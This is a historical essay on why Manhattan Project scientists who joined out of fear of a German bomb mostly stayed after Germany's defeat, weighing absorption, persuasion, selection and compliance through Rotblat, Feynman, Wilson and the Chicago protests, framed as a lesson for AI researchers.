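# Manhattan Project scientists and the nuclear weapons establishment: who was absorbed, who resisted, and the lessons for AI researchers

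## The bomb project, its scientists and what absorption means

The Manhattan Project was the programme, led by the United States with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. It began with a letter that Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, with the help of the Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein warned that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany was probably working on one. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010), reports that Szilard and his fellow refugees Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner thought they had a duty to alert Americans to the danger. Roosevelt approved uranium research that October because he would not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon.

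Germany had surrendered by the time the weapon was ready. In August 1945 the United States used it on two cities in Japan, which had no prospect of building a bomb. Most of the scientists who had joined because they feared Germany were still at work, and some of them later worked on the hydrogen bomb. That weapon draws much of its energy from nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. As far as historians know, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

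Some of the physicists may have come for one reason and stayed because the institution had changed them and they now belonged. AI researchers who think of joining a company to influence it often hear the story told this way, as a warning. But others may have had different reasons for staying, and the dates help a good deal in telling which reason applies to whom. The dates below come mostly from Gosling.

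| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover uranium fission in Berlin |
| August–October 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt, who sets up a uranium committee |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of an atomic bomb |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes command of the project |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's group achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago |
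| April 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos, New Mexico |
| 1944 | The Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence unit, finds that German work never got beyond the laboratory |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders |
| January 1947 | The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, takes over all US nuclear work, weapons included |
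| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1950s | Both powers add hydrogen bombs to their arsenals |
| 1954 | J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos, loses his security clearance (permission to see secret information) after an AEC hearing |

Accounts differ on when the fear of a German bomb ended. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that it began to ease in 1943, when the war turned against Germany, while Gosling writes that it lasted until the Alsos mission. Groves did not tell Secretary of War Henry Stimson until 23 April 1945 that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war. A physicist without access to intelligence reports could reasonably have kept worrying until Germany surrendered in May, but that fear was no longer a reason for the work done in the three months between the surrender and Hiroshima.

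The men in charge had a different aim well before then. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Byers cites earlier minutes that support this account. In May 1943 the project's governing committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, reasoning that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a bomb that failed to go off. The fear of Germany could still have been sincere, since a government can build a weapon out of fear of one enemy and plan to use it on another. But many scientists' reason for joining differed from the project's purpose almost from the start. By Groves's record, he and the undersecretary of war agreed in March 1945 that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go on. Groves added that wavering now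 would badly damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work.

### Sites, secrecy and the chain of command

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which a reactor can turn into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. The project pursued uranium-235 and plutonium at the same time. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago was the centre for reactors and plutonium research. The physicist Arthur Compton set it in motion in January 1942, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235; Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium in bulk; and Los Alamos designed and built the bombs.

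Very few of the people at these places were physicists with opinions about Germany. Groves counted some 79,000 construction workers and operators at Oak Ridge in April 1945, and about 6,100 people at Los Alamos. Gosling puts the whole workforce at about 130,000 at its peak, and the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000 over five years. Most of them did not know what their work was for, according to a historians' discussion in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Manhattan Project panel momentous assignments*. The question of absorption arises only for the minority who knew, because people who did not know they were building a bomb could not have a reason for building it, or lose one.

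Among those who did know, conditions differed by site. According to Byers, the Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems by 1944 and had time to discuss the world after the war. Those at Los Alamos were racing to assemble the weapon. Spare time may have been one reason protest later came from Chicago.

Under the project's secrecy policy, compartmentalisation, each worker received only the information his own job required. The rules kept people in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes the agreement that Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer reached in June 1943 on sharing information between Chicago and Los Alamos. Only data useful to the work at both places could pass, and only between people named in the agreement. Weapons, production reactors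 and timetables were off limits. Oppenheimer won more freedom inside Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts how he defended a weekly colloquium as good for morale, and how Groves gave way so long as technicians stayed out and nobody discussed production schedules or the engineering at other sites.

The best-known complaints about all this concerned speed. Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, quit Los Alamos after about a month because he thought Oppenheimer had to work with "three hands tied behind your back". These were objections on behalf of the bomb, and a man could make them loudly without having any doubts about what he was making. Doubts of the other kind had fewer outlets. Byers mentions Army orders that the younger Chicago scientists meet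 only in twos and threes, and one of them, John Simpson, recalled that he had not known that senior colleagues were worrying about the same questions as he was. Silence in such a place is poor evidence of agreement. (Nor was the secrecy watertight. The Federation of American Scientists (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, credits the project with setting the pattern for later secret programmes, and the title gives the number of leak investigations.)

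A laboratory director ranked some way below the people who decided what the bomb was for. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) made the director responsible for reaching the Military Policy Committee's goals as early as possible and for the secrecy of his civilian staff and their families. His duties did not include choosing those goals. Groves ran the whole project under the committee. Its chairman was Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, and its other members were a general, an admiral and Bush's deputy, James Conant, the president of Harvard. Bush hoped the committee would give scientists better access to decisions, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Above the committee, a small policy group that included Stimson advised the President. From May 1945 Stimson also had an Interim Committee to advise him on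 atomic policy, with a Scientific Panel made up of the physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence.

The scientists had some power in this structure, at least at the start. Groves first planned to make the Los Alamos staff military officers. Many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Groves backed down because he needed them and they had not yet signed on, though he kept the right to try again.

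### Four explanations of one career

Consider an invented physicist, Daniel Marsh. He joins the Met Lab in 1942 and tells a friend he is doing it because Germany may get the bomb. He moves to Los Alamos in 1944, keeps working after Germany surrenders, and signs no protest. He stays after the war to design better weapons, and in 1950 he begins work on the hydrogen bomb. Marsh is a case of conditional participation, which means joining for a stated reason that could cease to hold. Why does he carry on after Germany's surrender removes his reason?

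Marsh may have been a case of **absorption**, which means coming to serve an institution's aims after one's own reason for joining has lapsed, because of the effects of membership rather than new evidence or argument. Those effects include loyalty to colleagues, pride in difficult work, pressure to meet deadlines, and the status of the job. Because the definition is about causes, the fact that Marsh stayed is not enough to show absorption. We would also need evidence that he had held a different view before, that no new argument explains the change, and that people outside the laboratory who knew what he knew did not change in the same way.

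Marsh may instead have been persuaded. **Persuasion** is a change of position because of evidence or argument that would also be convincing outside the institution. He may have come to believe in June 1945 that the bomb would spare both sides an invasion of Japan, and the Soviet test of 1949 may have convinced him that his country needed a bigger weapon. He could have been persuaded even if he was wrong on both counts. The best evidence of persuasion is a reason he gave before or as he changed his mind, since people can always find a good argument for a job they have already decided to keep. A similar change of view among informed outsiders would also help, but because of the secrecy there were hardly any until August 1945. The comparison is easier after Hiroshima, though hydrogen bomb work was also secret.

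**Selection** is a change in an institution's average opinion caused by who leaves, who is removed and who is hired, without anyone having to change their mind. Suppose a laboratory has 100 scientists, 30 of whom object to further weapons work, and 20 of the objectors go home. The share of objectors falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and an observer who counts opinions before and after will think the laboratory has converted people. On this explanation, Marsh always wanted his country to have the bomb, whoever the enemy was, and he mentioned Germany in 1942 because everybody did. A record of his views from before he joined would show this, as would, for the laboratory as a whole, a count of the same individuals' opinions at two dates.

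Research on other institutions gives some reason to consider selection before absorption. Pollack (1998) reviewed the many studies from the 1960s and 1970s of whether service in international bodies changed people's attitudes. He found little if any evidence that it did, and concluded that self-selection could account for the favourable opinions of those who served. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, used surveys of senior European Commission officials from 1996 and 2002. She chose the Commission as a crucial case because its autonomy and clear mission made it more likely than other international organisations to bring its staff round to its own norms. She found that officials came to support those norms in several ways, few of which involved socialization by the Commission. This result may not apply directly to Los Alamos,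 where scientists lived behind a fence and had their mail censored. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who infers absorption from the opinions of the people who remained.

The last possibility is **compliance**, in which Marsh went on objecting but did the work anyway. He may have needed the salary, feared for his clearance, or thought that a scientist in wartime should do as the government asked. An objection in a private letter or memorandum from the time would show this, and so would a quick departure once he was free to leave. Outsiders are bad at guessing a man's beliefs from his position. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer who distrusted Oppenheimer's past Communist associations, predicted that Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his own future and reputation. His guess may have been shrewd, but it tells us little about what Oppenheimer believed.

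Psychologists have made much the same distinctions. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, revisits a theory he first set out fifty years earlier. People comply to win a reward or avoid a penalty, identify when they adopt a view to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, and internalise a view when it fits their own values. In his test, Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation, with a speaker who seemed to have power over them, to be attractive, to be credible, or none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires under different conditions. If the speaker had power, their change of opinion showed only when they thought he would see their answers. If he was attractive, it showed when he was on their minds, and if he was credible, it showed under all conditions.

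Identification is the closest of the three to absorption. Internalisation is a looser match for persuasion, since a person may adopt an idea because it suits his values, without any new evidence. Identification also suggests a test for absorption, since a view that depends on membership should weaken when the member leaves. I would not rely on this test too heavily.

A taped interview is minor compared with years in a closed town, and a view that began as loyalty can become a conviction that lasts after the job ends. Scholars of European politics use a similar set of mechanisms, which *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* calls strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion.

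Real careers may mix all of these. Marsh could have complied in the summer of 1945, found by 1947 that he no longer minded, and then heard a good argument in 1949 for what he was already doing. In that case, absorption describes one period of his life but not the next.

Much of the testimony about motives comes from long afterwards, when the witnesses knew about Hiroshima and the arms race and had reputations to protect. Simpson published his recollections in 1981. In a June 1965 interview, Groves could not say whether Roosevelt had ever asked about the project's progress (Nuclear Museum, 1965). Papers from the time are better evidence, but officials wrote memoranda to satisfy superiors, and from December 1943 the staff at Los Alamos knew that censors read their letters. The physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC, shortly before his death, that in the race against time he had forgotten to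 think about why he joined. This sounds like a first-hand description of absorption, but he was trying to recall, decades later, what he had failed to think about, which is hard for anyone to remember.

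## The argument for joining, and why most stayed after Germany's defeat

The physicists who joined because they feared a German bomb were following an argument with four premises:

1. Germany might build an atomic bomb.
2. Only the threat of a similar bomb could deter Germany from using it.
3. My work will make the Allied bomb arrive sooner.
4. When the German threat ends, I can stop, or influence how the bomb is used.

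Einstein made the case for the first premise in his August 1939 letter to Roosevelt. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that a senior German official's son worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments on uranium. He asked for faster research and closer contact between the physicists and the government, and did not mention deterrence. The second premise comes from a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote for the British government in March 1940. They argued that no shelter would protect people from an atomic bomb, so the best reply was a counter-threat with the same weapon. Britain should therefore start work on one at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with it. They thought Britain might well not want to attack with the bomb,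 because it would kill so many civilians.

Rotblat reached the same view separately. He had moved from Warsaw to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. At first he tried to ignore the idea of a bomb, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease" (quoted in The Independent). Over several months he convinced himself that the Allies needed the bomb, but only so that they could threaten to retaliate. He first explained this reasoning publicly in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans," he wrote (quoted in Miller, 2005, *leaving manhatten project*).

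The other two premises are implicit in what Rotblat did and said. In November 1939 he took a research plan to Chadwick, which made sense only if he thought his work would help. He also maintained for the rest of his life that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb. If so, he was committed to stopping when that fear went away.

### What the physicists could have known

The first premise was reasonable in 1939. Two German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin, and Germany still had excellent physicists. One physicist told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he had worried particularly about Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, because he and his friends did not know where the two men stood politically. He and his friends tried to alert the American government and to stop colleagues from publishing results that might help Germany.

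The German programme stayed small. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who came away thinking that a bomb could not arrive in time for the war. The Allies did not know this. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, Rotblat described how the fear persisted. Chadwick told him of strange German constructions on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium, and of a suspicion that the Germans meant to fire radioactive material at London. He asked Rotblat to work out whether this was possible, and Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of the material to do much harm.

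The difficulty of the work at Los Alamos was also some evidence against a German bomb. The United States was spending enormous sums, with its industry untouched by bombing, and still did not have a bomb. Rotblat inferred soon after he arrived that Germany, under attack from both sides, was very unlikely to have one first. In an interview quoted in Martin Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he explained that he went on working because the Germans might have found a shortcut. His inference was good, and so was his reservation, since the Americans' difficulties could not rule out an easier method.

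The Alsos mission reached Strasbourg in November 1944 and found papers showing that Germany had no large bomb project, which more or less settled the matter. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in the comments on the historian Alex Wellerstein's post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves was convinced by the end of November or the beginning of December, and tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. Lamperti writes in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012) that the conclusion became generally understood at Los Alamos even though nobody officially shared it. The first premise therefore stopped holding for a few people in late 1944, for others over the winter, and for the rest when Germany surrendered.

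The second premise was always weaker, largely because of the word "only". The Allies could also attack the German programme directly, and in February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that supplied it with heavy water. Deterrence requires an enemy who cares about the consequences. According to Underwood, Rotblat decided after Hiroshima that it would not have worked on Hitler, who would have used the bomb whatever happened to Germany. A British physicist in 1940 might still have argued that a doubtful deterrent was better than none. Lamperti thinks there is a strong case, with hindsight, that the Allies should not have built the bomb, but he cannot see how anyone could have justified deciding against it in 1940 or 1941.

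The third premise was truer for people who joined early. Rotblat could claim considerable influence from his work at Liverpool. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, experiments there contributed to the British MAUD report of 1941, which helped convince the Americans that a bomb was feasible. But at Los Alamos he was one of hundreds of physicists, measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, and nothing in his account suggests that his departure delayed the bomb.

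This is a problem for the fourth premise. The more a physicist's work speeds up the bomb, the more of the bomb exists by the time he has reason to stop. He can withdraw his future labour but not the results he has already produced, and other people will decide what to do with them. Those people had no plan to stop. According to the campaign site The Men Who Said No, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in October 1944 that the laboratory was under a "directive to produce weapons" and would stick to it. Lamperti recounts that in early 1945 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of Alsos, told an Army major whom Groves had assigned to accompany him that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, because now the Allies would not have to use theirs. The major replied that "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it".

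So a scientist who was free to stop could not assume that stopping would give him any influence. The fourth premise confused that freedom with influence. It was also the only premise a careful person could have tested before joining, by asking who would decide on the bomb's use and whether that person shared his condition.

### The physicists who declined

The argument also depends on the moral premise that it is permissible to build such a weapon to prevent someone else from using one, though its supporters seldom said so. Rotblat heard this premise rejected in August 1939, just before the war, when he went back to Poland and showed his calculations to his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics. He would not tell Rotblat what to do, but said that he would not do such work himself.

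Lise Meitner, in exile in Stockholm, gave the same answer in 1943 when she was invited to join the British team, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. She had worked out the physical explanation of fission with her nephew Frisch, who did go to Los Alamos. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* names her and Max Born, a German physicist in Edinburgh, among the leading physicists who refused any part in the project. Franco Rasetti, who had been Fermi's closest collaborator in Rome, was teaching in Quebec when he declined to join the Anglo-Canadian atomic laboratory in Montreal, because he thought that no good could come of new and more terrible means of destruction. He later gave up most of his physics to study fossils and wild flowers.

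Meitner and Born are unlikely to have underestimated the Nazis. Meitner had fled Berlin in 1938 and Born had lost his post at Göttingen in 1933, both because of their Jewish descent. They could have accepted everything Einstein wrote about Germany and still have refused to work on the bomb.

Isidor Rabi's objection was mainly practical. When Oppenheimer asked him to be associate director at Los Alamos, he preferred to stay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he was helping to develop radar. "We could lose it with insufficient radar," he said of the war. He thus doubted the most important form of the third premise, because a physicist who wanted to beat Germany might do more good elsewhere. Lamperti agrees, and argues that moving physicists from radar to the bomb must have lengthened the war in Europe somewhat. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how much radar work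 the moves delayed.

Rabi had other reasons too. His wife did not want to go to Los Alamos, and he had opposed bombing since seeing pictures of a Japanese raid on a suburb of Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". He admitted that he minded the bombing of Germans less, and his radar helped with it. He also visited Los Alamos and did some consulting. He refused to join mainly because he thought he was more useful elsewhere, though he felt some moral discomfort too. That left him free to help in a limited way, which Meitner and Rasetti had ruled out.

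The refusals did not stop the project, which found other people. But they affected who worked at Los Alamos, since some of the scientists with the firmest objections never went there.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat came to Los Alamos in early 1944. The agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill allowed only British subjects to take part. Other refugees in the British team became citizens overnight, but Rotblat refused because he meant to go home to Poland after the war. Chadwick, who led the team, persuaded Groves to make an exception.

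That March Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. According to the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, who had made a pact with Hitler over Poland, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had been too stunned to answer and that he may have mentioned the remark afterwards to one colleague, Martin Deutsch.

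Rotblat had thought only about Germany until he began talking with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist. Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on a special radio, and sometimes stayed to talk about how the discovery would affect politics. He expected an arms race between East and West, and was trying to interest Roosevelt and Churchill in preventing it. Rotblat said these conversations first made him aware of a scientist's personal responsibility.

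Rotblat stayed for about another eight months despite the dinner and the talks. Towards the end of 1944, Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and within a few days Rotblat asked to leave. A correspondent who had asked him why he left described his answer in the New York Review of Books in November 2005. Rotblat said that Groves's remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany made him decide to leave.

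Chadwick warned Rotblat that there would be trouble with the Americans, and passed on his request to leave to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos. The chief produced a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe to help her through some private distress. Chadwick knew of the visits, but they broke a security rule. The agents had invented conversations on specific dates. Rotblat could prove that he had been elsewhere on those dates, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless.

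He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and the New York Review's correspondent adds that officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he did. Chadwick and Rotblat agreed on a partly true cover story, that Rotblat was worried about his wife, Tola, who had been too ill to travel when he left Poland in 1939. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. On the way to New York, a box containing all his research notes and correspondence disappeared from the train. He sailed on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum reports that the United States kept him out until 1964 because of the spying accusation.

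He followed his conscience fully, doing no more work on the bomb after he left and later moving into medical physics. But his departure achieved nothing as a protest during the war, because nobody knew he had left in protest. At Los Alamos he had worked in the cyclotron group under Robert Wilson, an American physicist with pacifist beliefs. Wilson later wrote that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to leave, not knowing that someone from his own group had.

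### What historians question

The story comes almost entirely from Rotblat, who first told it publicly forty years later, and the details vary between accounts. He told Sherwin that Chadwick brought the German news in October 1944, and was quite sure of it when Sherwin objected that Alsos had not yet reported. The Department of Energy puts the conversation in November. Rotblat's accounts of Groves's remark also differ. In 1985 he gave only its meaning and said he could not vouch for the words. In 1989 he said Groves had called subduing Russia one purpose of the project, while in a version that Lamperti quotes it is "the whole purpose" and Rotblat remembers the words "to this day". This difference matters to someone deciding whether his employers have misled him.

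The remark is believable. Norris found from Groves's appointment book that Groves visited Los Alamos twice that March, which is consistent with the dinner having taken place. Groves also testified in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge of the project. Wellerstein also finds the remark plausible, though a little "too perfect".

Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, poses a more serious challenge. In a talk summarised by Wellerstein, he argued that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves had let some French scientists join the project in Canada, and in late 1944 they wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist. The resulting quarrel between Washington and London gave Chadwick a motive to clear foreigners out of the British team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Brown (2025), in *The physicist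 who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having Rotblat back at Liverpool, where no one knew more about cyclotrons. Brown calls the real circumstances "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, "but no less noble".

Rotblat recalled that Chadwick was unhappy and told him not to go. Chadwick may have meant this and only afterwards noticed how convenient the departure was. Rotblat may also have had other reasons for wanting to go home, as he had heard nothing for years from his wife, who he learned in 1945 had not survived. His 1985 essay begins with a warning that he has omitted personal matters, and that this "does not mean that they are unimportant". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with some parts of his account. None of this gives us a reason to think that he invented his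 objection, but it does suggest that leaving was easier for him than it would have been for an American with no laboratory waiting elsewhere and no superior who stood to gain.

The Department of Energy's history calls Rotblat the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons, and nobody has named another. But the claim is hard to verify, because the project's security officers made Rotblat give a family reason for leaving, and his real reason wasn't published until 1985. If another physicist had left under the same conditions and kept his promise, his file would record a sick parent or a teaching post. Los Alamos was also only one site in a very large programme. We can say with some confidence that no one left publicly on moral grounds during the war, but with much less confidence that no one left for moral reasons at all.

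### Those who stayed

Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. He had been ordered to keep silent at the time, so he relied on earlier conversations and on much later ones. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were willing to put it off until peace came, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought all these scientists had a social conscience, but that they were a minority. He wrote that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

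That last judgement comes from the one man who left, so we should treat it with care. But if it is even roughly right, most of the people at Los Alamos had never made their participation conditional on the threat from Germany, so they had no reason to reconsider when Germany surrendered.

Richard Feynman's reason for joining depended on the German threat. In a 1981 BBC interview, printed as *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he recalled that he had not wanted to interrupt his research, but joined because he knew of no reason why the Germans could not build a bomb if the Americans could. Everyone then worked very hard together, and he kept trying to make the project succeed because he had decided to do it. He said of Germany's defeat, "I simply didn't think, okay?", and called this immoral. He remembered drumming on the bonnet of a jeep at the parties after Hiroshima. Soon afterwards he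 sat in a New York restaurant working out how much of the city such a bomb would destroy, and for a time he thought it was pointless for anyone to build a bridge.

Feynman offers no argument for having stayed, which is what makes his testimony useful. He could easily have mentioned Japan.

Wilson's case is more complicated, because he did raise the question. He told the story in 1982, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*. Some time between January and April 1945, when the war in Europe looked nearly won, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that Army intelligence would make trouble for him. Wilson said it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people met in the cold cyclotron building and discussed why they were still making a bomb.

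Oppenheimer came and dominated the meeting. He pointed out that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If they didn't know about the bomb, he argued, the peace they designed would already be out of date. Wilson and his friends already suspected that the military would keep the weapon secret after the war if it could. They concluded that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, so that everyone would know a future peace had to deal with it.

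This argument could have convinced someone outside Los Alamos, and it especially appealed to the people in the room, who disliked secrecy and worried about the next war. But like the German argument, it depended on a date. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June. Los Alamos did not test a bomb until 16 July, so the Charter was signed before anyone knew whether the weapon worked. There is no sign that Wilson's group met again to discuss whether their reason still held. One could still argue that governments needed to know about the bomb sooner or later, but that is a reason to announce or demonstrate it, and Wilson could not ensure that anyone would do either.

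Wilson's other recollections are hard to reconcile with his account of the meeting. Twenty-five years after the first bomb test, he wrote a piece commemorating it in which he wondered why Germany's defeat had not made him re-examine his part in the work. "The thought never occurred to me", he wrote, and as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the question either. But in his 1982 account, he had called a meeting on that question a few months before Germany surrendered. Perhaps the meeting settled the matter so thoroughly that nobody thought of reopening it after the surrender, or perhaps one of the memories is wrong. In another reflection that Lamperti quotes, Wilson said that he would have liked to stop and could not understand why he had not, except that stopping "was not in the air".

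### Japan as a new reason

The best defence of those who stayed is that the war with Japan had not ended. American troops were fighting on Okinawa until June 1945, and commanders planned to invade the main Japanese islands on 1 November. Byers notes that the commanders expected massive loss of life. A physicist with a brother in the Pacific did not need an institution to persuade him that ending the war quickly was worth a few more months of work. On this view, he had joined to help win a war against aggressors, and it would have been strange to leave before it was won.

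The argument also convinced at least one person who had declined to move to Los Alamos. Rabi accepted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because he thought they helped end the war quickly, although he believed Japan was already defeated. He had some ties to the project as an occasional consultant, but he had a job he valued elsewhere and no decision to stay that he needed to justify.

Critics reply that Japan could have surrendered without an invasion. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November, and certainly by the end of the year, even without the bomb. Historians still dispute this. Even if the survey was right, its staff had access to Japanese officials and records that no physicist had in June 1945, so a physicist who thought then that an invasion would be necessary could have been mistaken in good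 faith.

A harder problem is that the new reason for building the bomb differed from the old one. Los Alamos scientists knew that Japan could not build a bomb, so there was nothing to deter. Someone who had joined to prevent the use of atomic weapons, as Rotblat had, could stay to help defeat Japan only by deciding that the Allies should use one first. That decision may have been right, but it was a reversal, and anyone who had made it consciously should remember doing so. Feynman did not remember making such a decision. A physicist who had joined simply to win the war, however, would not have needed to change his mind.

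### Which accounts fit absorption

Feynman's case is the clearest. If we take him at his word, he was absorbed without adopting the Army's opinions, because he stopped asking the question that had brought him there. The scientists who wanted to see the test before they debated the bomb's use are a less clear case. They were already curious when they joined, but by postponing the debate until the test, they tied their thinking about the bomb's use to the project's schedule.

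Scientists were persuaded if they came to believe at the time that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. The careerists Rotblat described were complying. Wilson seems to have been persuaded at first and absorbed later. Oppenheimer convinced him early in 1945 with an argument that Wilson could have examined and rejected, but "absorbed" better describes him in the months after that argument no longer applied.

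Wilson's actions after leaving Los Alamos offer some support for this. He returned to his pacifist sentiments and refused to take part in any secret weapons work. But he had also seen the first test and heard the news of Hiroshima, which depressed him intensely. Either could have changed his mind even if he had stayed.

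## The Franck Report, the Szilard petition and the Chicago poll

Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos ended with a decision to finish the bomb. In Chicago, similar discussions led to a report to the Secretary of War, a petition to the President and a poll of the staff in June and July 1945. According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, most of the early concern about using the bomb came from the Met Lab, where small groups were questioning its use by the start of 1945.

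### Why the protest came from Chicago

The Met Lab's scientists had more spare time than their colleagues at Los Alamos, and they also had a new worry. Byers writes that as the fear of a German bomb eased, many project scientists began to fear a nuclear arms race after the war.

On 1 June the government's Interim Committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton, who ran the Met Lab and sat on the Scientific Panel, wanted scientists to take a large part in such decisions, so the next day he briefed his staff on the committee's findings. Gosling credits this briefing with the burst of activity that followed.

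Outside Chicago, the protest caught on only at the Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, which had close ties to the Met Lab. Howard Gest, a young chemist who signed a petition there and later studied its history, recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that he had moved from Chicago with his whole research group in 1943. The staff at Los Alamos never had a petition to sign, so we can infer little about their opinions from the lack of signatures. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she believed the military had decided long before to use the bomb.

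The Chicago scientists worked on the same project as their colleagues at Los Alamos, under the same secrecy rules, yet many of them still remembered why they had joined. In July 1945, seventy of them signed a petition telling the President that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States and that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. Working on the project was therefore not enough to absorb a scientist. The pace of work at Los Alamos may have made the difference, but the two laboratories also had different directors and different access to news.

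### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

Szilard tried to reach President Roosevelt in early 1945, before anyone in Chicago wrote a report. Germany was close to defeat, and he wanted to tell Roosevelt that the original reason for building the bomb had gone. According to *False Dissenters* (Kirstein, 2001), Einstein gave Szilard a letter of introduction, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before Szilard could meet him.

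Szilard then took a memorandum to James Byrnes, whom the new President, Harry Truman, was about to make Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to pass it on, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). By Szilard's later account, Byrnes thought the bomb would make Soviet leaders easier to deal with, while Szilard thought it would start an arms race. Byrnes was also Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, which made him one of the few people who could have put Szilard's case to both the committee and the President.

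### The argument of the Franck Report

After Compton's briefing, Szilard joined a committee of seven Met Lab scientists under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Germany as a refugee. They finished their report on 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, later said that Franck and Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

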